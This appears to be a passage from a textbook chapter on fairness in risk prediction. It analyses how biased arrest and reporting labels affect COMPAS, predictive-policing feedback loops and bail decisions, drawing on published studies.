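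Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had described the same arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. In a group of n people, a tool produces FPR × (1 − p) × n false positives and (1 − FNR) × p × n true positives, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The ratio of the two counts is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting these equal gives

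FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The recorded base rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool with a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups would therefore have a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

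Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that among people assessed too late for a full two-year follow-up, ProPublica had dropped only those with no new arrest. The file therefore contains 998 too many reoffenders, and removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changes the predictive values but barely changes the false negative rates. The false positive rates stay the same because they involve only people without a new arrest. The calculations below use ProPublica's file as published, as most of the literature does.

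### Hidden reoffenders

Every number in the COMPAS dispute, including the base rates, is based on arrests. Chouldechova notes this at the end of her paper, citing FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants with no new arrest probably did reoffend, and if police catch one group's offenders more often than the other's, both the base rates and the error rates could be misleading. In that case, the measured error rates could differ even in a population where the groups reoffended equally. Many people had taken Chouldechova's result to mean that the difference was a by-product of unequal reoffending and would disappear in such a population.

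In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) analyse how far label errors can change a fairness evaluation. They make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that some reoffenders escape arrest but nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit. The second is that the labels of Black defendants are correct, which is obviously false and is assumed only to keep the exposition short. The error rate for white defendants can then be read as how many more reoffenders go unrecorded among them than among Black defendants.

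Let α be the share of all white defendants who reoffended without a new arrest. Then α = α₀ + α₁, where α₀ covers the hidden reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk and α₁ covers those it rated high risk. The table gives the recorded shares for the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's file, and the shares after hidden reoffenders are counted as reoffenders. In the table's symbols, the first digit is the recorded outcome and the second is the rating.

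| White defendants | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: no new arrest | p₀₀ = 46.4% | p₀₁ = 14.2% |
| Recorded: new arrest | p₁₀ = 18.8% | p₁₁ = 20.6% |
| True: did not reoffend | p₀₀ − α₀ | p₀₁ − α₁ |
| True: reoffended | p₁₀ + α₀ | p₁₁ + α₁ |

The true false positive rate follows from the third row. The people who really did not reoffend make up p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α of the group, and COMPAS rated p₀₁ − α₁ of the group high risk among them, so

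FPR* = (p₀₁ − α₁)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α),

where the star marks a rate for true reoffending. Once α is fixed, the denominator is fixed too, and only α₁ can vary. The rate is lowest when COMPAS rated every hidden reoffender high risk (α₁ = α) and highest when it rated them all low risk (α₁ = 0). The same reasoning on the other cells gives all three bounds:

(p₀₁ − α)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

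p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p₁₀ + α)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

PPV ≤ PPV* ≤ (p₁₁ + α)/(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The bounds are sharp, meaning that some arrangement of hidden reoffenders attains each end. They require α to be no larger than both p₀₀ and p₀₁, since otherwise at least one of those cells would be too small to hold all the hidden reoffenders.

### If both groups reoffended equally

Setting α = 0.12 adds about 295 hidden reoffenders and raises the white reoffending rate from 39% to 51%, the rate recorded for Black defendants. If the disparities came only from unequal base rates, we would expect them to shrink at this value. The next table gives the two extremes and a middle case in which police miss white reoffenders at random, regardless of their score.

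| | White, recorded | White, all hidden reoffenders rated low | White, missed at random | White, all hidden reoffenders rated high | Black, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 29% | 16% | 5% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% | 63% |

If white defendants reoffended at the same rate as Black defendants, their true false positive rate could be anything from 5% to 29%, and their true false negative rate anything from 37% to 60%. Neither range reaches the figure for Black defendants, so both gaps would remain. In the middle case, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 21.4 percentage points to 28.5. Predictive parity, the developer's defence, would also fail, because 77% of white defendants with a high rating would have reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. Under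 Chouldechova's formula, a tool can satisfy every criterion when base rates are equal, but equal base rates don't guarantee that COMPAS would.

Where the true values fall in these ranges depends on who the hidden reoffenders are. COMPAS scores rise with the number of earlier offences on record. People who are good at avoiding arrest will tend to have short records and low scores, which would put the true values nearer the second column and make the gap in false negative rates wider than it looks. But someone who commits many crimes may have a high score and still avoid arrest for two years. In simulations, Fogliato and colleagues varied how the chance of being caught depends on a person's risk, and the hidden reoffenders were always spread over both ratings. They therefore regard the extreme columns as too pessimistic, though the data do not rule them out.

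Fogliato and colleagues also estimated the number of hidden reoffenders, using the assumptions described earlier for data with no false positives. Assuming a constant catch rate within each group and some defendants who are certain to reoffend, they estimated that police miss 12–18% of white reoffenders and 7–12% of Black reoffenders, depending on the algorithm. Under the stronger assumption that the features fully determine whether each defendant will reoffend, the estimates rise to about 55% and 43%. They trust neither set of estimates, because nobody's reoffending is that predictable and the models were only about 66% accurate.

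### What the data exclude whatever α is

Some conclusions require no assumption about α. Correcting the labels moves hidden reoffenders from the group of apparent non-reoffenders to the group of reoffenders. This raises the white false positive rate only if COMPAS gave high ratings to fewer than 23% of them, the rate among apparent non-reoffenders, and lowers the white false negative rate only if it gave high ratings to more than 52% of them, the rate among recorded reoffenders. These conditions cannot both hold. So if Black labels are correct, the two true racial gaps cannot both be smaller than the recorded gaps, and both are larger if COMPAS gave high ratings to between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues prove this for any tool that flags recorded reoffenders more often than recorded non-reoffenders, as any tool better than chance does.

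The cell counts also limit how low the false negative rate for white defendants could be. It would be lowest if every white defendant with a high rating had reoffended and no low-rated ones had beyond those recorded. COMPAS would then have missed 461 of 1,315 reoffenders, or 35%, which is still more than the 28% recorded for Black defendants. The false positive rate could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%. The predictive value can only be higher than recorded, because every hidden reoffender with a high rating turns a false positive into a true one.

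These comparisons become less certain if some Black defendants also reoffended without a new arrest. The bounds hold for each group separately. If 5% of Black defendants did so, for example, the group's false positive rate lies between 39% and 50% and its false negative rate between 26% and 34%. If the share is above about 5.6%, the bounds no longer guarantee that white defendants have the higher false negative rate. The analysis leaves out false arrests, which would wrongly label some defendants as reoffenders.

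The other evidence in COMPAS's favour is at least as fragile. Northpointe cited the scores' similar accuracy for both groups, with an AUC of about 0.69 for each, as a sign of equal treatment. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. With α = 0.12, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely above chance, to 0.84.

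Even fewer hidden reoffenders would break calibration across the two groups. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration when the label is rearrest, but it would fail if just 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being rearrested. If we assume that at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score are hidden, it would take 30.

The same analysis can also show that a tool that looks biased may not be. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overstate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score would be calibrated for reoffending. An official who lowered white offenders' scores to fix the apparent error would then understate their risk of reoffending.

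### How large is the error?

Whether α = 0.12 is plausible depends on how often police catch reoffenders in each group. If Black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended at the same rate, the recorded rates imply that a white reoffender was about 77% as likely to be rearrested as a Black one. The FBI's clearance rates don't show how often police catch reoffenders, because they give the share of crimes solved, while the label records whether a person was rearrested at all. For example, a person who commits five property crimes, each with an independent 19.4% chance of being solved, has a 66% chance of at least one arrest.

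The evidence differs greatly by type of crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. ProPublica's label covers misdemeanours as well as felonies, so it includes drug arrests.

Many researchers consider arrest a much better label for violent crime, for three reasons. The racial make-up of offenders whom victims describe in national surveys roughly matches that of arrests. Earlier studies of crimes known to police found that Black offenders were, if anything, less likely to be arrested than white offenders. Officers also have less discretion to overlook robbery than cannabis possession. Recent validations of risk tools have therefore often used violent rearrest.

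In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined this view using police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated the share that led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
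|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

In these data the error runs opposite to the one in the COMPAS example. For every type of offence, police arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders, so the offenders who were not arrested are disproportionately Black. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% led to an arrest. Police arrested the two groups at similar rates within each area. But half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders were in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 points higher for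 white offenders.

Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, or both may explain the pattern. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) also fitted regression models that adjust for the circumstances of each crime. For assault, the remaining racial difference was close to zero, while for robbery, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders. They warn against relying heavily on either estimate, because its size and sometimes its sign changed depending on which incidents they gave more weight. For instance, being white was associated with a higher chance of arrest when the victim was white, but with a similar or lower chance when the victim was Black.

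The study covers only crimes that police knew about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The records also count most Hispanic people as white. Still, the results weaken the argument for using violent arrests as the label. Matching racial shares in surveys and arrests would show that the two groups' arrest rates are similar on average, but a risk tool predicts for individuals. A tool trained on arrests from both Memphis and Nashville will understate the risk of people like those in Memphis, whatever their race. It will also understate the risk of people who tend to commit rape compared with those who tend to commit aggravated assault, because rape seldom leads to an arrest. Violent arrests are also scarcer. In ProPublica's sample for the violent score, 652 of 4,020 defendants had one.

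Fogliato and colleagues (2021) caution that correcting arrest labels without accounting for how race, offending and arrest are related may enlarge a tool's racial disparities. One such correction divides each group's arrests by its arrest rate. Suppose a Black and a white defendant in Nashville have the same probability of rearrest. Dividing by the arrest rates for simple assault across all 16 states (43% for Black offenders and 57% for white offenders) would make the Black defendant's estimated risk a third higher than the white defendant's, although police in Nashville arrest both groups at similar rates. Tuning a tool until it looks fair on rearrest carries a similar danger, because the tool can become less fair as a predictor of reoffending.

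### Estimating offending in Harris County

Bounds give a range of possible values, and police data omit unreported crimes. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used surveys to try to account for those crimes. They sampled 10,000 people from court records from Harris County, Texas, covering 1992 to 2012, and calculated their scores on four risk tools in current use. They left out COMPAS because its formula is secret.

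They began with the usual comparison, matching Black and white people of the same sex and age band with similar arrests for each type of offence. Black people scored slightly higher. They then estimated how many crimes each group had committed. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey that asks people about their own offences and arrests. For violent and property crime, they used one that asks victims who the offender was and whether police made an arrest. For each type of crime in each group,

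unobserved crimes = λ × (arrests / arrest rate) − arrests,

where λ is the share of the group's crimes that people already in the court records committed. Finally, they distributed the unobserved crimes at random among the people in each group, giving more to those with more arrests for the same offence, and matched people again on the resulting totals.

| Risk tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated crimes |
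|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points of each tool's range. They grow because the tools count recorded offences. Suppose police make an arrest for one in ten drug offences by Black people and one in twenty by white people. If a Black person and a white person each commit 20 offences, the Black person has two arrests and the white person has one, so the Black person gets a higher score. Matching on arrests hides this because it compares a Black person with 20 offences to a white person with 40, who also has two arrests. Arrests are therefore a problem both as features and as labels, and police patrol patterns influence both.

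The estimates depend heavily on guesses about λ and about how strongly past arrests should influence who is assigned the unobserved crimes, because the data determine neither. Zilka and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.3 and 1 and a range of values for the other parameter. The gap between Black and white people persisted throughout, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. They also applied national arrest rates to a single county. To test how much this might matter, they multiplied the arrest rates of Black people by up to five, which roughly doubled the gaps. They did not try lower rates, although the police data suggest that these may be more accurate for assault and robbery. The gaps also do not directly measure the tools' error, because the tools are supposed to predict future risk, which may differ between people with equal past offending.

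Zilka and colleagues recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest differs most between groups, and testing each tool against local patterns of enforcement. The first suggestion avoids the mistake of using a single correction factor for each race, since it treats drug arrests differently from arrests for assault. Following it still requires knowing how arrest rates differ in the place where a court will use the tool, and that place has labels only for people who were free to reoffend. For the longer term, the researchers call for studies that follow the same people over many years and record both their offences and their arrests.

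## Arrest records shaped by where police are sent

The discussion so far has treated arrest records as fixed, but many police forces use them to decide where to patrol. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can send extra patrols there. Officers on those patrols record some crimes they would otherwise have missed, and the software is then trained on these records too. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data it later learns from.

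### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated such a loop with an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest US vendors. The algorithm comes from earthquake research. It gives each square on a city map a background crime rate and raises the forecast after every recorded crime, much as one earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks:

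predicted rate on day t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the square's background rate, tᵢ is the day of each earlier recorded crime, θ is the expected number of follow-on crimes per crime, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. The model does not use race as an input.

To check the forecasts, Lum and Isaac estimated how many drug users lived in each square without using police data. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population matched to the demographics of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

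Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged squares that police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second run, they assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the squares it was already targeting.

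One objection is that people do not always use drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. She adds that the feedback result does not depend on the survey. That is right, but the result does depend on the 20% figure, which is assumed rather than estimated.

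PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The simulation therefore shows what the algorithm does with biased records, not what the company's product did in Oakland. The Markup (2021) describes a further defence, a finding by PredPol's founders that arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. But Lum and Isaac point out that analysts often work from the same records, in which case similar arrest rates would not show that either the software or the analysts followed the real pattern of crime.

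### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn model from probability theory. Suppose a police force has one officer and two districts. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, coloured by district. Every morning the force draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, which happens with probability λ, the force adds another ball of that colour. The force records no crime in the other district that day.

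Suppose λ is the same in both districts and the record starts with 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south, perhaps because police used to patrol the north more. The chance of adding a northern ball is 0.6λ and the chance of adding a southern one is 0.4λ, so we should expect 60% of new records to come from the north whatever λ is. After 900 more recorded crimes, the expected totals are 600 and 400. If the force had chosen the district each day by tossing a fair coin, the expected totals would be 510 and 490, and the north's share would be falling toward half.

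In any one city, chance moves the north's share up or down at first, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40, the average is 60%, and there is a 95% chance that the final share lies between about 50% and 69%. With 6 and 4, the average is still 60%, but there is a 25% chance that the south ends up with more patrols than the north. Neither pair of starting counts makes the share converge to the correct value of 50%. The police have no reason to notice the error, because the north keeps producing about the share of crimes they would expect from the record.

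The file has no count of visits. The officer finds crime on the same fraction of visits to each district, but the urn contains only the visits that turned up crime.

When crime rates differ slightly, the long-run outcome is more extreme. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the north and 11% of visits to the south, the south's share of new records always exceeds its share of old ones, and in the long run all patrols go south. Ensign and colleagues hold that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give the south 52%. The shift can be very slow, though. If the record starts with 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south, then on the average path the south draws level after about 7,000 recorded crimes and reaches 90% of the record after about a hundred trillion.

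Patrols concentrate in one area much faster if crime rates differ more between areas and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data to simulate the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed after every round. Over 1,000 days, the simulation converged towards sending every patrol to one of them, which had only 56.7% of their combined estimated drug use.

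### Discounting what patrols discover

The correction is to keep a discovered crime less often if a patrol was more likely to be there. If p is the probability of a patrol in the north, the force keeps a northern discovery with probability 1 − p and a southern one with probability p. The chances of adding a ball are then

north: p × λ(north) × (1 − p), and south: (1 − p) × λ(south) × p.

Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), so new records arrive in the ratio of the two crime rates, whatever p is. The table shows 100 days of the example above, assuming the officer finds a crime on half of all visits.

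| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes found | 30 | 20 |
| Proportion kept | 40% | 60% |
| Crimes added to the record | 12 | 12 |

As new records accumulate, they outweigh the biased initial data. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm this way, without changing the algorithm. Without the filter, the algorithm's allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share. With the filter, they fluctuated around the right share but were still very noisy.

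Their filter is a form of the weighting by 1/P(S = 1 | x, a) that corrects for ignorable selection, and it has similar requirements. Every district must have some chance of a patrol, and the force must know that chance. If officers spend 60% of their time in the north but the log records 50%, the filter keeps half of the discoveries from each district and the imbalance remains. The force must also know which crimes its officers discovered and which residents reported, because only discoveries depend on patrols.

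The most demanding assumption is that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but officers stop twice as many people in the north and so discover twice as much of the crime there. The corrected record will settle at two to one, because weighting by patrols corrects only for where officers were, not for what they did there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail without this assumption.

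Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, since people can call the police from a district without patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally and both follow true crime rates, the urn formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7% than 100% is. For many kinds of crime, reports make up an even larger share. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, while police at the scene report about 6%. In a trial of hot spot policing in Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Runaway feedback is therefore a more serious worry for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls the police, than for burglary.

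### Crimes that victims report

PredPol has said it avoids arrest data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether that is enough to prevent bias. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. The share of victims who reported the crime to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

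They simulated six years of crimes from these figures, then deleted the unreported ones according to each district's reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol's, once on all the crimes and once on only the reported crimes. Each day the model chose 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots, covering about 5.7% of the city. The simulation included no patrols, so feedback could not affect the results.

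The model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. Trained on reported crimes, it chose 20.4% of the right number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% do. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, a square needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as in Kennedy for the model to select it. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the earthquake model did not cause these disparities.

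Differences in reporting do not always disadvantage poor areas. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues found no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate. Reporting also depends on policing. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, particularly those of Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Simulations often omit these differences. For example, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood of Baltimore, and lists this among its limitations.

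Dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate, which the survey provides, brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the right level, but often in the wrong squares. In the simulation, every crime within a district was equally likely to be reported, so the division is correct on average and much of the remaining error is chance. If a square in Usaquén has 20 crimes, victims might report one or five of them, and dividing by 13% gives estimates of 8 or 38. More data would reduce this error. In a real city, reporting also varies from street to street, and more district-level data would not correct for that. The survey also records where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

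Without a survey, an analyst can still look for areas with unusual reporting patterns. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas whose crime records are otherwise similar. According to the paper, a divergence between them is not an estimate of the missing crime.

### Why past arrests can mislead

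Uneven policing also affects forecasts about people. A tool such as COMPAS predicts rearrest partly from earlier arrests, and its designers might consider adding the person's neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that including every feature that could help can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, because an algorithm can ignore useless ones.

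Their argument starts from a structural model, a set of equations stating what causes what. Let Z be the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, Y₀ and Y₁ past and future criminal behaviour, and Ỹ₀ and Ỹ₁ past and future arrests. Then

Y₀ = bZ + U₀ and Y₁ = bZ + U₁

Ỹ₀ = eZ + cY₀ + V₀ and Ỹ₁ = eZ + cY₁ + V₁.

The number b is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, e is the effect of policing on arrests, and c is the effect of behaviour on arrests. The U and V terms stand for all other influences. U₀ and U₁ have covariance d, because people who offended before tend to offend again. All five variables have mean 0 and variance 1.

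Behaviour and policing both cause past arrests, so past arrests are a collider, a variable with two or more causes in a model. Comparing people with the same value of a collider creates a link between its causes, even if those causes are otherwise unrelated. For example, suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit 20 offences each on average, and police make an arrest for one offence in five in the first neighbourhood and one in ten in the second. If one person from each neighbourhood has three arrests, the person from the first has probably committed about 15 offences and the person from the second about 30.

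If both now move halfway back towards the average, the first will commit 17.5 offences and the second 25, so the first can expect 3.5 arrests and the second 2.5. Among people with equal records, then, living in the heavily policed neighbourhood predicts more arrests but less crime. A model trained on arrests as a stand-in for crime will predict more crime for those living there, when it should predict less.

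### When to leave a feature out

The theorem compares two predictions of the recorded label. Ŷ(X) is the best one from features X alone, and Ŷ(X, Z) is the best one when Z is added. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

E[(Ŷ(X, Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] ≥ −2 E[Cov(Ŷ(X, Z), Y | X)].

The left side is the increase in error, measured on the true label, from adding Z. If, among people with the same X, the larger model's predictions tend to fall as the true label rises, the covariance is negative and adding Z must increase the error.

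For a single feature Z that enters the model linearly, this gives a sign condition. The model should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the recorded label and the true label have opposite signs. In the structural model with b = 0, the covariance of neighbourhood with future behaviour, given past arrests, is −ecd, which is negative when e, c and d are all positive. The corresponding covariance with future arrests is positive.

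Omitting neighbourhood (Z) helps whenever its weights for predicting arrests and behaviour have opposite signs, but it can also help when the signs match. Suppose a linear model trained on arrests gives Z a weight of k. If the right weight for predicting behaviour is positive but less than k/2, omitting Z is still better because zero is closer to the right weight than k is. When e, c and d are all 0.4, the signs are opposite only for b below about 0.09, but omitting Z reduces the error for b up to about 0.38. If the recorded label is instead the true label plus noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice holds and extra features do no harm, given enough data to estimate their weights.

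### Felony arrests and health costs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models on real rearrests. One used age, number of past arrests, and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The other left out the area. As nobody knows who reoffended, they simulated offending with the formula

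log-odds of a new offence = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed area. The unknown ρ determines how offending differs between areas for people of the same age with the same number of arrests. They tried values from −2 to 2. The model without the area ranked offenders better when ρ was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This illustrates the theorem on realistic features, but it can't tell us which ρ is right for the county.

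Their second case study, which uses the synthetic version of the hospital data from the health-cost study, includes a measure of the true outcome. Two models predicted future medical costs, one from 150 predictors and the other from only the 128 that describe current health, which exclude demographics and past costs. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. At every programme size they considered, the 128-predictor model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients.

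This is stronger evidence than the simulated offences, to the extent that recorded conditions measure illness. It doesn't show that each of the 22 omitted predictors was harmful, because the researchers removed them together. A hospital with data on chronic conditions could also use those as training labels instead. Leaving features out is most useful when the training data lack the true label, but it is also hardest then to know which features to leave out.

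### The sign that the data do not contain

An analyst needs two correlations to apply the sign condition. The analyst can compute the correlation between Z and the recorded label from the file. The other correlation involves the true label, and many values of that correlation are consistent with the same file. Two versions of the structural model, both with c = d = 0.4, illustrate this.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
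|---|---|---|
| Effect of neighbourhood on behaviour (b) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of policing on arrests (e) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of neighbourhood and future arrests, given past arrests | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Covariance of neighbourhood and future behaviour, given past arrests | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Should the model include neighbourhood? | No | Yes |

Neighbourhood, past arrests and future arrests have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no amount of arrest data can answer the question in the last row. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a small group of people, too few to train a model but enough to choose its features. If that is impossible, they recommend simulating the true label under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for felony arrests.

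### Modelling the measurement process

A model that leaves out neighbourhood treats three arrests as equal evidence everywhere, even when leaving it out is the better choice. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose keeping neighbourhood and using it to work out what an arrest record implies about behaviour. Their model treats the true outcome as an unobserved variable. One layer describes how the outcome depends on the features, and another describes how the outcome and features together produce the recorded label. A Bayesian analyst gives each unknown number a prior, a probability distribution describing what is known before seeing the data, and then updates it on the data.

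In the arrest example, the layers are the structural equations above. Arrest data determine the sum e + bc, which is 0.4 in both worlds, but not b or c separately. Estimates of b and c therefore depend on their priors, no matter how many records there are. A prior concentrated near b = 0 favours world 1, and one concentrated near b = 0.5 favours world 2.

In simulations, the Bayesian model predicted behaviour better than either regression for every value of b tested, and almost as well as a model trained on true behaviour. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, unlike those of the regressions. But Mikhaeil and colleagues had centred the priors for b and c on the true values, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When they supplied wrong values instead, accuracy fell, and a wrong b made the errors depend on neighbourhood again. The simulations show how much good outside information about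 b and c improves predictions, but they don't show that such information is available for crime.

Such information exists for diabetes. About 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues assume that each person has an underlying severity, that severity above zero means diabetes, and that a doctor diagnoses it only above a higher threshold. They set separate thresholds for insured and uninsured people to reproduce the two percentages, and assume that nobody has a false diagnosis. The model then learns from diagnoses alone. They tested it on a national health survey that also measured blood sugar, which revealed undiagnosed cases.

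Ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses underestimated everybody's risk. Including insurance as a feature made this worse for uninsured people, because the model learned that they have fewer diagnoses. For both groups, the Bayesian model's predicted risks closely matched those of a model trained on true diabetes status. Accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but the model trained on true status reached only 86.1%. The main benefit is better risk estimates, which clinics would use to decide whom to test.

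That benefit depends entirely on the two percentages. If doctors really missed 40% of uninsured cases, a model that assumes 29% would count only about 85 of every 100 cases, yet it would fit the diagnoses as well as a model with the correct percentage. Researchers can check the percentages with blood tests. They have no comparable test for unrecorded crime, so Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying b and c over plausible values to see how much the predictions change.

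## Bail decisions: outcomes seen only for those released

Police records omit many crimes that did happen, whereas jailing a defendant until trial prevents him from skipping a court date and leaves him little chance to commit a new crime in the community. Courts therefore have meaningful labels only for the defendants they release. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that these labels are a poor test of a predictive model because the released defendants are not a random sample.

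Bail hearings in New York City usually last a few minutes. The judge sees the charge and the criminal record, then releases the defendant, sets bail, or orders detention. In the notation above, S is 1 if the defendant goes free, and Y is 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct once free, by missing court or being rearrested. Rearrest is a flawed measure of reoffending, as the COMPAS case showed, and the methods below inherit that flaw. The judge may also notice things that are not in the file, such as the defendant's manner or a relative in the courtroom. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when the judge sets bail, release also depends on whether the defendant can pay it.

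### What the released defendants reveal

Suppose a court handles two groups of defendants, and police rearrest the same share of released defendants in each. As with the patients whom a doctor chose to test, a group's full rate, meaning its rearrest rate if the court released everyone, is s · m + (1 − s) · u. Here s is the share released, m is the rearrest rate among them, and u is the rate at which the jailed defendants would have been rearrested, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

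| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70% | 90% |
| Rearrested, among those released | 20% | 20% |
| Released and rearrested, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| Jailed, so outcome unknown | 30% | 10% |
| Lowest possible full rate (u = 0) | 14% | 18% |
| Highest possible full rate (u = 1) | 44% | 28% |

Group 1 could be riskier than group 2 by as much as 26 percentage points, or safer by as much as 14. The width of each range is the share of the group in jail. The extremes are implausible, since 14% would mean the judges jailed only harmless members of group 1, and 44% would mean they jailed only dangerous ones, but the data are consistent with both.

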